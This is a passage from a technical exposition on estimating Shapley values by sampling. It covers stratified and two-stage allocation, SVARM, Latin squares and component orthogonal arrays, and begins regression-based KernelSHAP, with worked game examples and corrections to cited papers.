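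An error ratio of 0.69 means that structured sampling removed about half the variance. But 5,000 structured orders take up to a million evaluations, and 5,000 simple ones take half a million. A million evaluations would allow 10,000 simple orders, which would reduce the error of simple random sampling to about $16/\sqrt2\approx11.3$ per cent in the first run and $13/\sqrt2\approx9.2$ per cent in the second. The two methods are therefore about equally accurate on these games at equal numbers of evaluations. Van Campen and colleagues compare the methods at equal numbers of marginal contributions and report similar running times, as one would expect if neither program reuses values.

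### Which games gain from position strata?

When the user wants every player's value, proportional allocation has to remove more than half of the variance to make up for its extra evaluations. When the user wants only one player's value, simple random sampling also needs two evaluations per draw, so any reduction in variance lowers the error for the same number of evaluations.

Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues (2017) report gains from stratification of around 30 per cent on average and more than 80 per cent in the best case, in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*. The gain varies because a player's position in the ordering affects its marginal contribution far more in some games than in others. For the 2009 test games, the effect of position can be worked out from the rules of each game. In the table, the Electoral College figures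 use a normal approximation, and the last column assumes proportional allocation and that the user wants every player's value.

| Game and player | Share of variance between positions | Variance for equal evaluations (simple random sampling = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric voting, any player | 100% | 0 |
| Airport, costliest aircraft | 82% | 0.36 |
| Spanning tree, any player | 50% | 0.99 |
| Electoral College, largest state | about 36% | 1.3 |
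| Shoes, any player | 4% | 1.9 |
| Electoral College, state with 3 votes | about 2% | 2.0 |

In symmetric voting with 1,000 players, a player adds 1 if exactly 500 others came before it and 0 otherwise, so one draw per position gives the exact value. The most expensive aircraft adds 10 when it joins first, 4.4 on average when it joins second and 0.5 when it joins eleventh. In the shoe game, the number of players who came before gives little information about whether left or right shoes are in short supply.

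The two Electoral College rows differ because a large state has a more than one-half chance of being the pivot at a range of positions near the middle. A state with three votes is rarely the pivot even there, so almost all its variance remains within strata. Stratifying by position therefore reduces the error only slightly for the players whose values simple random sampling estimates worst.

Stratifying by position removes half the variance in the spanning tree game. A player with $h$ others ahead adds $101-200h/99$ on average, which falls from 101 to about −97, except in the last position, where the player adds 1. This contradicts Illés and Kerényi, who describe the game as "totally resistant to stratification" and cite the 2017 paper for this. However, each stratified draw takes twice as much computation, which cancels the gain.

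### Estimating the stratum variances first

Castro Cantalejo and colleagues deal with the unknown $\sigma_h$ by sampling in two stages. They treat each combination of a player and a position as a stratum, $n^2$ in total. They first divide half the budget equally among the strata and use these draws to estimate each stratum's mean and variance. They then use the estimated variances to divide the other half, adding no draws to strata that already have more than their share. The final estimate pools the draws from both stages.

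In the three-player game with 360 draws, the first stage uses 180, or 20 for each of the nine strata. Only the middle positions of players 1 and 3 show any variance, so each gets about 90 of the remaining 180 draws. Player 1's standard error is then about 0.08, compared with 0.13 under equal allocation and 0.23 with 120 simple random orders. Part of the improvement comes from moving draws away from player 2, who needs very few.

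*Assessing Antithetic Sampling for Approximating Shapley, Banzhaf, and Owen Values* (2023) and Han, Morstyn and McCulloch's *Estimation of the Shapley Value of a Peer-to-Peer Energy Sharing Game* (2019) later described the method with draws proportional to the estimated variances, whereas Neyman's rule uses the standard deviations. For two equally likely strata with standard deviations 1 and 3, equal allocation gives a variance of $5/m$ and Neyman allocation gives $4/m$. Allocation by variance puts nine tenths of the draws in the second stratum and gives $5/m$ again. With any number of equally likely strata, allocation by variance gives the same error as an equal split among the strata whose contributions vary, so its only advantage over equal allocation is that it wastes no draws on strata whose contributions are constant.

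Pooling the two stages also causes a bias. *Assessing Antithetic Sampling for Approximating Shapley, Banzhaf, and Owen Values* describes the two-stage estimator as unbiased, but that is true only if the sample sizes do not depend on the data. Consider a stratum in which a player adds 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The first stage takes two draws, and the second takes eight more if those two differ. In 81 per cent of cases both first draws are 0, so the estimated variance is zero, no more draws follow, and the estimate stays at 0. On average, the pooled estimate is 0.042 instead of 0.1. The bias shrinks as the first stage grows, but it is largest for rare contributions, which are also hard to estimate by simple random sampling. Averaging only the second-stage draws, with at least one in every stratum, would remove the bias.

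Sampling with replacement can also waste draws on small strata by taking more draws than there are coalitions. A player's first and last positions each have only one possible coalition ahead of the player, and the second and next-to-last positions each have $n-1$. Han and colleagues compute these strata exactly and move the saved draws to the second stage. The players in their game are households with solar panels and batteries, and each evaluation finds the cheapest battery schedule for a coalition over a day.

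### Allocation from known ranges

Neyman's rule needs standard deviations, but a user may know only bounds on each coalition's worth. Maleki and colleagues assume two numbers $a$ and $b$ such that $a|S|\le v(S)\le b|S|$ for every coalition $S$. The marginal contribution of a player who joins $k$ others then has a range of at most $d(k+1)$, where $d=2(b-a)$. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each stratum and summing over strata gives an error bound proportional to $\sum_k(k+1)/\sqrt{m_k}$. The bound is smallest when $m_k$ is proportional to $(k+1)^{2/3}$, so later positions get more draws.

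In the three-player game, the tightest values are $a=0$ and $b=3.5$, which give range bounds of 7, 14 and 21, while the true ranges for player 1 are 0, 5 and 0. The rule puts 45 per cent of the draws in the last position, even though player 1 always adds 6 there. The resulting variance is $2.04/m$, hardly better than the $2.08/m$ of equal allocation.

The bound itself has a flaw. Maleki and colleagues simplify it with an inequality between power means and lose a factor of $\sqrt n$ on the way. With that factor restored, their guarantee is weaker than the one Hoeffding's inequality gives for simple random sampling. Adding up the strata's errors is too pessimistic, because the errors are independent and partly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality also applies directly to the whole weighted average. If $r_k$ is the range in stratum $k$ and $m_k$ is proportional to $r_k$, the error is, with probability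 at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_k r_k\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The same formula holds for simple random sampling, with the overall range in place of the average stratum range. When the stratum ranges grow in proportion to $k+1$, their average is about half the largest, so stratification needs about a quarter as many draws for the same guarantee.

### Adjusting the allocation during sampling

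Burgess and Chapman (2021), in *Approximating the Shapley Value Using Stratified Empirical Bernstein Sampling*, use both ranges and observed variances to choose samples. Empirical Bernstein inequalities bound the error of an average by the sum of two terms. The first grows with the sample standard deviation and shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, and the second grows with the range and shrinks like $1/m$. Burgess and Chapman derive such an inequality for stratified Shapley estimates and choose each new draw to minimize the bound.

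The range term matters when nonzero contributions are rare. If every draw from a stratum has been 0, its sample variance is zero and the two-stage method would stop sampling it. Its range term is still positive, so a rule that minimises the bound can return to it. The user has to supply the range. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) notes that working out the allocation during sampling adds computation, but this extra computation matters only when evaluations are fast.

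### Using each coalition for every player

Stratified sampling spends two evaluations on one player's contribution because it evaluates pairs of coalitions that differ by that player. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* gives up the pairs. The Shapley value is a difference of two averages,

$$\phi_i=\phi_i^+-\phi_i^-,$$

where $\phi_i^+$ is the average worth of the coalition just after $i$ joins and $\phi_i^-$ is its average worth just before. One can estimate the two averages from different coalitions, and a single coalition can count towards the averages of many players.

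The first algorithm, SVARM, alternates between two kinds of draw. For the positive averages, it picks a size $s$ with probability $1/(sH_n)$, where $H_n=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$, then draws a random coalition of that size and uses its worth to update $\phi_i^+$ for every member $i$. Player $i$ belongs to a random coalition of size $s$ with probability $s/n$, which cancels the $1/s$, so every size is equally likely among the draws that contain player $i$, as the Shapley value requires. For the negative averages, SVARM picks size $s$ with probability $1/((n-s)H_n)$ and updates every player outside the coalition.

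A draw of the first kind contains player $i$ with probability $1/H_n$, or about one in five for 100 players. With a budget of $T$ evaluations, of which $2n$ go to a first sample for every average, the variance satisfies

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\le\frac{2H_n}{T-2n}\left(\sigma_i^{+2}+\sigma_i^{-2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_i^{+2}$ and $\sigma_i^{-2}$ are the variances of the coalition worths behind the two averages. Simple random sampling has variance $n\sigma_i^2/T$. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* presents the change from $n$ to $\log n$ as a significant improvement, on the assumption that the variances do not depend on $n$.

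That assumption makes SVARM look better than it is in many games. Suppose that worths lie between 0 and 1 and that no player ever lowers a coalition's worth. Then $\sigma_i^2\le\phi_i$, as the previous section showed, and the Shapley values sum to at most 1, so the average of $\sigma_i^2$ over the players is at most $1/n$. The average variance of simple random sampling is therefore at most $1/T$, whatever the value of $n$. The worths can still vary a lot. In a majority vote among 100 equal players, the sum $\sigma_i^{+2}+\sigma_i^{-2}$ is about 50 times $\sigma_i^2$. SVARM's bound would be lower than the variance of simple random sampling only if this ratio were below about 9.6.

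Stratified SVARM removes the part of this variance that comes from coalition size. It keeps a separate average for each player and each size, one for coalitions with the player and one for coalitions without. With five players, the coalition {1, 3, 5} updates the averages of players 1, 3 and 5 for joining two others, and the averages of players 2 and 4 for the three players they would join. Every evaluation thus updates every player. The algorithm evaluates all coalitions of size 1, $n-1$ and $n$, which takes $2n+1$ evaluations, and then draws at least one coalition for each remaining average. With 100 players, this start takes 1,141 evaluations, about as many as 11 random orders. If $W$ is the cost of the start, then

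$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\le\frac{2\log n}{n\,(T-W)}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n-3}\left(\sigma_{i,\ell}^{+2}+\sigma_{i,\ell+1}^{-2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma_{i,\ell}^{+2}$ is the variance of worth among coalitions of player $i$ and $\ell$ others, and $\sigma_{i,\ell+1}^{-2}$ is the variance among coalitions of $\ell+1$ players that exclude $i$. If a coalition's worth depends only on its size, as in a majority vote where each player has one vote, all these variances are zero and the estimates are exact.

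The opposite case is an additive game, in which each player adds a fixed amount to every coalition but the amounts differ between players. Simple random sampling gives every Shapley value exactly from a single order. Stratified SVARM does not, because coalitions of the same size have different worths. Stratified SVARM therefore works best when worth depends mainly on coalition size, and worst when each player adds nearly the same amount to every coalition.

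In tests on airport, shoe and random unanimity games, with each run repeated 100 times, Stratified SVARM had a clearly lower mean squared error than simple random sampling for the same number of evaluations. SVARM without strata rarely did as well as Stratified SVARM. In the shoe game, position accounts for only 4 per cent of the variance of marginal contributions, so most of the gain must come from using each sampled coalition to estimate every player's value.

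### When position is the wrong stratum

With proportional allocation, stratifying by position doesn't reduce the error if a player's average contribution is the same in every position. Suppose player 1 adds 1 when joining player 2 alone, loses 1 when joining player 3 alone, and adds nothing when first or last. The average is zero in all three positions, and the variance per draw is 1/3 with or without strata. Neyman allocation still reduces it to 1/9, because the contribution varies only in the middle position. If the spread were also the same in every position, no allocation could reduce the variance.

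Strata based on something other than position can remove variance that position strata leave. In the shoe game, a left-shoe owner adds 1 exactly when more right shoes than left shoes came before. Strata that fix how many shoes of each kind came before therefore leave no variance, while position strata remove 4 per cent of it. *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (Alizad and Milani, 2025) applies this idea to games whose players are rows of database tables and where a coalition's worth is the answer to a query on its rows alone. Its strata fix how many rows come from each table.

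In one of their examples, a query adds up the revenue from a customer's order. The players are one customer row, one order row and four rows for the items bought. The order row adds nothing unless the customer row and at least one item row are already present. Stratifying by position leaves 17 per cent of the order row's variance, while stratifying by the numbers of customer rows and item rows already present leaves 0.2 per cent, which comes from the items' different prices.

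The number of strata is the product of the numbers of possible counts for each table, so it grows quickly, and a small budget cannot cover every stratum. Alizad and Milani merge neighbouring counts to reduce the number of strata. In an adaptive version, they also split the budget into rounds and allocate each later round by Neyman's rule, using standard deviations estimated from earlier draws. On TPC-H, a standard benchmark for database queries, both versions had lower errors than simple random sampling and stratifying by coalition size.

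## How do Latin squares and orthogonal arrays choose which orders to sample?

Structured random sampling balances the positions of one player at a time, which requires extra evaluations. A Latin square balances them for all players at once, because it is a set of $n$ orders of the $n$ players in which every player appears in every position exactly once. Yang and colleagues estimate Shapley values from randomly chosen Latin squares. They also use a larger design, the component orthogonal array, which balances the positions of every pair of players.

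### Latin squares

The six orders of three players form two Latin squares. Averaging the marginal contributions within each square of the three-player game gives:

| Latin square | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1), (3, 1, 2) | 14/3 ≈ 4.67 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 | 2 |
| (1, 3, 2), (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) | 3 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 | 11/3 ≈ 3.67 |
| Shapley value | 23/6 ≈ 3.83 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 | 17/6 ≈ 2.83 |

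Player 2's estimate is exact in both squares. Player 1's is 5/6 too high in one and 5/6 too low in the other. If we pick a square at random, player 1's estimate is right on average and has a variance of 25/36, or about 0.69. Three independent orders give a variance of 2.16.

Three structured orders miss player 1's value by the same amount, but their estimates do not add up to 10. The Latin square's estimates do, because they come from complete orders, and the estimator can reuse computed worths as in simple random sampling. (With three players, one square already evaluates all seven coalitions, so exact computation would cost no more. With ten players, a square takes at most 91 evaluations and exact computation takes 1,023.)

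A Latin square exists for any number of players. One way to build it is to draw a random order, then replace each player's number with the next one, with 1 following $n$, and repeat until there are $n$ orders. Starting from (2, 5, 1, 4, 3), this gives (3, 1, 2, 5, 4), (4, 2, 3, 1, 5), (5, 3, 4, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 5, 3, 2). Yang and colleagues shuffle the rows and columns of a fixed square, which is equivalent.

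Every order belongs to exactly one square of this kind, so a random starting order gives all $n!$ orders the same chance of being sampled, which makes the estimate unbiased. The random start is necessary because a program that always used the first square in the table would give player 1 a value of 14/3 on every run. For a larger sample, one draws several squares independently and averages their estimates.

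### Balancing pairs of players

A player's marginal contribution depends on which players come before it, and a Latin square does not balance how often each player comes before another. In the five orders above, player 1 comes before player 2 only twice.

A component orthogonal array is a set of orders in which every ordered pair of players fills every pair of positions equally often. Five players form 20 ordered pairs, so the number of orders must be a multiple of 20. In general, for $n$ players, it must be a multiple of $n(n-1)$ (Stokes and Xu, 2022, *A Position-Based Approach for Design and Analysis of Order-of-Addition Experiments*).

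For five players, 20 of the 120 orders are enough. Number both the players and the positions from 0 to 4. Choose a number $a$ from 1 to 4 and a number $b$ from 0 to 4, and put player $ax+b$ in position $x$, keeping only the remainder after division by 5. The 20 choices of $a$ and $b$ give these orders:

| | $b=0$ | $b=1$ | $b=2$ | $b=3$ | $b=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1$ | 01234 | 12340 | 23401 | 34012 | 40123 |
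| $a=2$ | 02413 | 13024 | 24130 | 30241 | 41302 |
| $a=3$ | 03142 | 14203 | 20314 | 31420 | 42031 |
| $a=4$ | 04321 | 10432 | 21043 | 32104 | 43210 |

Each row is a Latin square, because adding 1 to $b$ replaces every player with the next. To see that the whole table also balances pairs, take two different positions $x$ and $y$ and two different players $i$ and $j$. An order with $i$ in position $x$ and $j$ in position $y$ must satisfy

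$$ax+b\equiv i,\qquad ay+b\equiv j\pmod 5.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $a(x-y)\equiv i-j$. Because 5 is prime, every nonzero number has an inverse modulo 5, so dividing by $x-y$ gives exactly one $a$, which is nonzero because $i$ and $j$ are different. The first equation then gives exactly one $b$. Exactly one order therefore puts player $i$ in position $x$ and player $j$ in position $y$. For example, player 3 in position 1 and player 0 in position 4 require $a+b\equiv3$ and $4a+b\equiv0$, so $a=4$ and $b=4$, which gives the order 43210.

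Shuffling the last three columns of the array in the same way for all 20 orders gives another array. For five players there are six such arrays, including the original, and no order appears in more than one. For $n$ players there are $(n-2)!$ arrays, which together contain every order exactly once. Choosing an array at random therefore gives every order the same chance of being sampled, so the estimates are unbiased too.

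The construction needs division, which fails modulo 4 because 2 has no inverse there. With $a=2$ and $b=0$, for example, the rule gives 0202, which is not an order. A finite field solves this problem. It is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. A field with $n$ elements exists exactly when $n$ is a power of a prime, such as 4, 8, 9 or 71. With the field's addition and multiplication, the two equations have one solution as before. The four-element field gives 12 of the 24 orders of four players. Yang (2024), in *Approximation of the Shapley Values Based on Experimental Designs*, documents an R package that builds both designs. For eight players, the user supplies the polynomial $x^3+x+1$, which defines multiplication in the eight-element field, and the package builds an array of 56 orders.

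### Where the arrays come from

The arrays were first used for order-of-addition experiments, in which the result depends on the order of steps such as adding chemicals or giving drugs. Yang, Sun and Xu (2020), in *A Component-Position Model, Analysis and Design for Order-of-Addition Experiments*, introduced component orthogonal arrays as a way to test only some of the orders. Their regression model has an effect for each component in each position, and they show that an array estimates these effects as efficiently, for its size, as an experiment with all the orders. According to Stokes and Xu, the arrays are an instance of what C. R. Rao called orthogonal arrays of type I in 1961.

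Stokes and Xu reprint the results of an experiment with four lymphoma drugs. The experimenters gave one drug every four hours and measured how strongly the sequence inhibited cancer cells 24 hours after the first dose. They tried all 24 sequences, so we can test how well the arrays estimate the average over all orders from only some of them, as in Shapley estimation. The results range from 27.8 to 56.5 and average 45.2. The 12 sequences in the array from the four-element field average 44.2, and the other 12, which form the only other array of this kind, average 46.2. Each array's average is off by about 1.0, whereas the average of 12 sequences drawn independently would have a standard error of 2.1.

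Another family of designs balances which component comes before which, regardless of their exact positions. Its regression model goes back to a 1995 paper by R. C. Van Nostrand. Georgiou, Evangelaras and Stylianou (2026) explain in *Exact optimality and foldover designs in order-of-addition experiments* that with four or more components, the number of orders in such a design must be a multiple of 12. The design can be smaller than a component orthogonal array, with 12 orders instead of 20 for five components and 48 instead of 72 for nine.

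Yang and colleagues prefer the component orthogonal array because it balances absolute positions, which suits estimating an average over all orders. The example of a majority-vote game with five players supports this preference. The third player to join makes the coalition win, so each player's Shapley value is 1/5. No set of 12 orders can give this value exactly, because 12 orders cannot put each of the five players third equally often. The array of 20 orders puts each player third four times and gives 1/5.

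Georgiou and colleagues also cite a proof by Liu, Zhou and Liu that component orthogonal arrays are optimal for estimating the coefficients of a broad class of regression models. The proof does not bound the error of a Shapley estimate.

### Games in which the estimates are exact

In a Latin square, each player appears in every position equally often. So if a player's marginal contribution depends only on that player's position, its average over the square's orders equals its average over all orders. The same holds if the contribution is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's position. An orthogonal array extends this to terms that depend on two players' positions.

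A Latin square gives exact Shapley values for the symmetric voting game. If a coalition needs more than half of an even number $n$ of players to win, the pivotal player is always in position $n/2+1$, which is fifth when there are eight players. Each player is fifth in exactly one of the square's eight orders and contributes 1 in that order and 0 in the others, so the estimate is 1/8, the true value. Eight independent random orders would give a variance of $7/512$ and a standard error of 0.117, almost as large as the value itself.

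Component orthogonal arrays are also exact when each contribution is a sum of terms that depend on whether one particular other player came earlier. This covers every game that has only pairwise interactions. In such a game, player $i$ has a worth $a_i$ alone, players $i$ and $j$ together produce an extra $w_{ij}$, and a coalition's worth is the sum of these amounts over its members and pairs. Player $j$ then adds $a_j$ plus $w_{ij}$ for every player $i$ who came earlier. In an array, every pair of players fills every pair of positions equally often, and half of those pairs of positions put $i$ ahead of $j$. Player $i$ therefore comes before $j$ in exactly half the orders, and the estimate is

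$$\hat\phi_j=a_j+\frac12\sum_{i\ne j}w_{ij},$$

which is the Shapley value. The game of cities sharing the income from a highway network is of this type. An order and its reverse also put each player ahead of each other player exactly once, so in these games two orders are enough.

When a contribution depends only on whether one other player came earlier, and the number of players is prime, Latin squares built from shifts have a third of the variance of the same number of independent random orders. Suppose there are three players, and player 2 adds 1 if player 1 came earlier and 0 otherwise, so that the Shapley value is 1/2. The two Latin squares give estimates of 2/3 and 1/3, with a variance of 1/36, while three independent orders give a variance of 1/12. The variance falls because player 1 is more likely to have come earlier if player 2 stands late or player 1 stands early, and the square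 balances both players' positions. Yang and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that Latin squares do no better than simple random sampling for such contributions. Their example comes from sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input of a model contributes to the variance of its output, and its inputs are correlated in pairs.

Interactions among three or more players are what the array leaves unbalanced. Take the unanimity game on three out of five players. Whichever of the three comes last adds 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. An array has 20 orders, which is not a multiple of 3, so it cannot give 1/3. In the array above, players 1, 2 and 3 come last among the three in 7, 6 and 7 orders, so the estimates are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. Enumerating all the possible arrays and squares gives the exact variances, averaged here over the three players:

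| Sample of 20 orders | Average variance | Its square root |
|---|---|---|
| Independent orders | 0.0111 | 0.105 |
| Four Latin squares | 0.0033 | 0.058 |
| One component orthogonal array | 0.0011 | 0.033 |

In this game, the array has a tenth of the variance of simple random sampling and a third of the variance of Latin squares, but its estimates are not exact.

### What the variance theorem leaves open

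Suppose the estimator averages over $K$ independently drawn squares or arrays with $r$ orders each, where $r=n$ for a square and $r=n(n-1)$ for an array. Let $\sigma_j^2$ be the variance of player $j$'s contribution in a single random order. The main theorem of Yang and colleagues is that both estimators are unbiased and that

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_j)=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{rK}+\frac{r-1}{rK}\,C_j,$$

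where $C_j$ is the average covariance between player $j$'s contributions in two different orders of the same square or array. The first term is the variance of simple random sampling with the same number of orders. The second appears because the orders within a design are not independent. For player 1 in the three-player game, a single Latin square has $r=3$ and $C_1=-79/36\approx-2.19$, so the variance is $2.16-1.46\approx0.69$, as before.

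The designs therefore reduce the variance exactly when $C_j$ is negative. Yang and colleagues expect this to be common, though they say it cannot be proved in general. The orders in a design differ as much as possible, so they expect an input with a high contribution in one order to tend to have lower ones in the others. In their simulations of a manufacturing system, the variance for a few inputs was slightly larger with a square or an array than with simple random sampling. The variance summed over all inputs was always smallest for the arrays and largest for simple random sampling.

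An orthogonal array can be much less accurate than independent orders or Latin squares. In one game with five players, numbered 0 to 4, the coalitions {0, 1, 4} and {0, 2, 3} are worth 1 and all others are worth 0. Player 0 adds 1 when it arrives third, after players 1 and 4 or after players 2 and 3, and adds nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value is 1/15. In any array of 20 orders, player 0 comes third four times. In a third of the arrays, each of those four orders puts one of these pairs before player 0, and the estimate is 4/20. In the other arrays, none of the four does, and the estimate is 0. The variance is 0.0089, nearly three times the 0.0031 of 20 independent orders. Four Latin squares, which also use 20 orders, have a variance of 0.0022.

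The array does badly here because the numbers in both winning pairs (1 + 4 and 2 + 3) add up to 0 modulo 5, so it either contains both pairs repeatedly or misses them altogether. Shuffling the players' numbers before building each array would reduce the variance to 0.0044, which is still higher than that of simple random sampling. The game is contrived, since a fourth member makes a winning coalition worthless, but it shows that arrays are not better than simple random sampling in every game.

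The theory is stronger for numerical integration, which averages a function of several variables from a limited number of points. *Orthogonal Arrays* (Lin and Stufken, 2025) describes two designs that resemble the ones used here. A Latin hypercube spreads the points evenly over the range of each variable, which removes the part of the variance that comes from single variables. Points based on an ordinary orthogonal array spread evenly over each pair of variables and also remove the part that comes from pairs. Both results hold up to a remainder that becomes negligible as the sample grows. But the size of a component orthogonal array is tied to the number of players, so one cannot enlarge it to shrink the remainder for a given game.

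Because the orders within a Latin square or orthogonal array are dependent, the usual standard error, calculated from the spread of contributions across single orders, is wrong. One has to draw several designs and use the spread of their estimates instead. This is easier with Latin squares, since with 101 players, 10,100 orders make 100 squares but only one array, which is not enough to estimate the error.

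### Null players

The number of players is often not a prime power, which can make the smallest array impossible. An array with the minimum $n(n-1)$ orders is called a sharply 2-transitive set of permutations in algebra. *Sharply transitive sets in PGL2(K)* (2021) notes that such sets correspond to affine planes of order $n$, which are finite geometries with $n$ points on every line. Lorimer (1973), in *A property of the groups PΓL(m, q), q≥5*, states the same equivalence for projective planes. No plane of order 6 exists, so no array with 30 orders of six players exists.

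Larger arrays are still possible, such as one with 60 orders of six players in which each pair of players fills each pair of positions twice. *Construction of component orthogonal arrays with any number of components* (Huang, 2020) gives a construction that does not depend on prime powers, and *A new method of finding component orthogonal arrays for order-of-addition experiments* has tables of arrays for four, five and six components.

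Yang and colleagues instead add null players, who contribute nothing to any coalition, until the number of players is a prime power. The other players' Shapley values do not change, by the dummy axiom. Adding one null player to a six-player game makes seven players, and an array of 42 orders is enough. Yang and colleagues add two null players to van Campen and colleagues' network of 69 people, so one array has $71\times70=4{,}970$ orders. A null player's arrival requires no evaluation, because it leaves the coalition's worth unchanged. The estimates remain unbiased and still add up to $v(N)$, and the variance formula has the same form.

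Null players do reduce accuracy somewhat, as the three-player game shows. Three is prime, so this game needs no null players, and its array consists of all six orders and gives the exact values. If we nevertheless add two null players, numbered 0 and 4, and use the array of 20 orders in the table, the estimates for players 1, 2 and 3 are 3.80, 3.40 and 2.80, compared with true values of 3.83, 3.33 and 2.83. The pairwise interactions still average out exactly. The errors come from the game's single three-way term, the −2 in its decomposition into unanimity games, which the array assigns to players 1, 2 and 3 in 7, 6 and 7 of the 20 orders instead of equally often.

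Player 2's estimate is wrong because the array balances positions among all five players, while player 2's contribution depends on its position among the three real ones. It contributes 4 in the middle and 3 elsewhere, and it is in the middle in 8 of the 20 orders instead of a third of them. With null players, arrays therefore lose their guarantee of an exact answer in games like symmetric voting. They keep it in games with only pairwise interactions, because each player still comes before each other player in half of the orders.

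Latin squares need no null players and are the practical choice for large groups. Yang and colleagues also analysed a network of 279 nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans*. The next prime power is 281, so an orthogonal array would need 78,680 orders, and they estimated that running these would take about two days. They used Latin squares of 279 orders instead.

### The airport game with 101 aircraft

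For their main accuracy test, Yang and colleagues used an airport game with 101 aircraft, a prime number, and runway costs from 1 to 10. The formula for airport games gives a Shapley value of 0.406 to each of the five aircraft that need the most expensive runway. They compared simple random sampling, structured random sampling, Latin squares and component orthogonal arrays at ten sample sizes, from 10,100 orders (one array or 100 Latin squares) to 101,000 (ten arrays or 1,000 squares). They repeated each estimate 1,000 times and measured the squared error against the true values.

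Simple random sampling had much larger errors than the other three methods. Orthogonal arrays were more accurate than Latin squares, and both gave more consistent results than structured sampling. Yang and colleagues show the errors only in boxplots, so the size of each gain is hard to tell from their paper.

The rules of the game imply that the contribution of one of the five costliest aircraft in a random order has a variance of 1.65. Simple random sampling therefore has a standard error of 0.0128 with 10,100 orders, about 3 per cent of the value, and 0.0040 with 101,000 orders. As in the 100-aircraft game, about four fifths of the variance comes from the aircraft's own position in the order. Balancing positions alone should reduce the standard error at 10,100 orders to about 0.006, which simple random sampling would need about 50,000 orders to match.

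A game in which position matters this much favours all three balanced methods. The boxplots compare the methods at equal numbers of orders. At equal numbers of evaluations, structured sampling would do worse, while Latin squares and orthogonal arrays would keep their full advantage over simple random sampling.

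## How does least-squares regression estimate Shapley values?

Regression approximates the value function itself, whereas most of the estimators so far average marginal contributions. It evaluates a sample of coalitions and finds an amount for each player so that adding up the members' amounts best predicts each coalition's worth. These amounts are the estimates. The method relies on a theorem published by Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau in 1988, that with the right weights, the best-fitting amounts over all coalitions are exactly the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee used regression in 2017 in KernelSHAP, which explains a machine-learning model's prediction by treating the model's inputs as players.

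### The Shapley value as a best fit

An additive function gives every player $i$ a fixed amount $\beta_i$ and predicts that a coalition is worth the sum of its members' amounts. Require the amounts to add up to $v(N)$, and choose them to minimise

$$R=\sum_{\emptyset\ne S\ne N}w(s)\Big[v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Big]^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

where $s$ is the size of $S$. The theorem states that the minimum lies at $\beta_i=\phi_i$ for every player.

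The weights make every coalition size count equally when the fit compares two players. Since $\binom ns s(n-s)=n(n-1)\binom{n-2}{s-1}$, the weight is $w(s)=1/\big(n\binom{n-2}{s-1}\big)$, and $\binom{n-2}{s-1}$ is the number of coalitions of size $s$ that contain player $i$ but not player $j$. The total weight of these coalitions is therefore $1/n$ for every $s$ from $1$ to $n-1$.

The proof uses this comparison. At the minimum, the weighted errors of the coalitions that contain $i$ have the same sum for every $i$. Subtract the condition for $j$ from the condition for $i$. The coalitions with both players cancel, and what remains is

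$$\beta_i-\beta_j=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})}{\binom{n-2}{|T|}}.$$

This is the average change in worth when $i$ takes $j$'s place in a coalition, with every coalition size equally likely. Collecting terms in the coalition formula for the Shapley value gives the same expression for $\phi_i-\phi_j$. The regression coefficients and the Shapley values have the same differences and the same total, so they are equal.

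### Fitting the three-player game

With three players, all six coalitions between the empty one and the full one have weight 1/3, so the weights drop out. Because the amounts must sum to 10, the error for {2,3}, which is $4-\beta_2-\beta_3$, equals $\beta_1-6$. Rewriting the other pairs in the same way leaves the sum

$$(\beta_1-1)^2+(\beta_1-6)^2+2(\beta_2-3)^2+\beta_3^2+(\beta_3-5)^2.$$

With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, the normal equations are

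$$2\beta_1-7=\lambda,\qquad 2\beta_2-6=\lambda,\qquad 2\beta_3-5=\lambda.$$

Adding them gives $20-18=3\lambda$, so $\lambda=2/3$, and the amounts are 23/6, 20/6 and 17/6, the Shapley values.

Suppose we evaluate only {1}, {2,3}, {2} and {1,3}, together with the full group. The terms for player 3 disappear from the sum, so the third equation becomes $0=\lambda$. The fit is $\beta_1=3.5$ and $\beta_2=3$, and player 3 gets the remaining 3.5. Players 1 and 3 therefore get equal estimates, although player 1's true Shapley value is one unit higher.

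The coalition and complement that belong to each player average 3.5, 3 and 2.5 for players 1, 2 and 3. These averages add up to 9, one less than the total of 10. If the sample omits a player's pair, that player gets the whole missing unit instead of a third of it. Omitting player 2's pair gives (3.5, 4, 2.5), which wrongly ranks player 2 first. Omitting player 1's pair gives (4.5, 3, 2.5), which has the right ranking. The three fits that each omit one pair average to the Shapley values.

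Less balanced samples give worse estimates. Fitting the regression to the coalitions {1}, {2}, {3} and {1,2} gives (2.4, 4.4, 3.2), which ranks player 1 last instead of first.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP replaces the sum over all coalitions with a sample:

1. Evaluate the full group.
2. Draw $T$ coalitions at random, each with probability proportional to its weight $w(s)$, and evaluate them.
3. Find the amounts that add up to $v(N)$ and minimise the sum of squared errors over the sample.

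Step 3 uses no weights because the sampling has already applied them. If $z$ is the vector with a 1 for each member of a sampled coalition and a 0 for everyone else, and $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ are the sample averages of $zz^\top$ and $z\,v(S)$, the solution is

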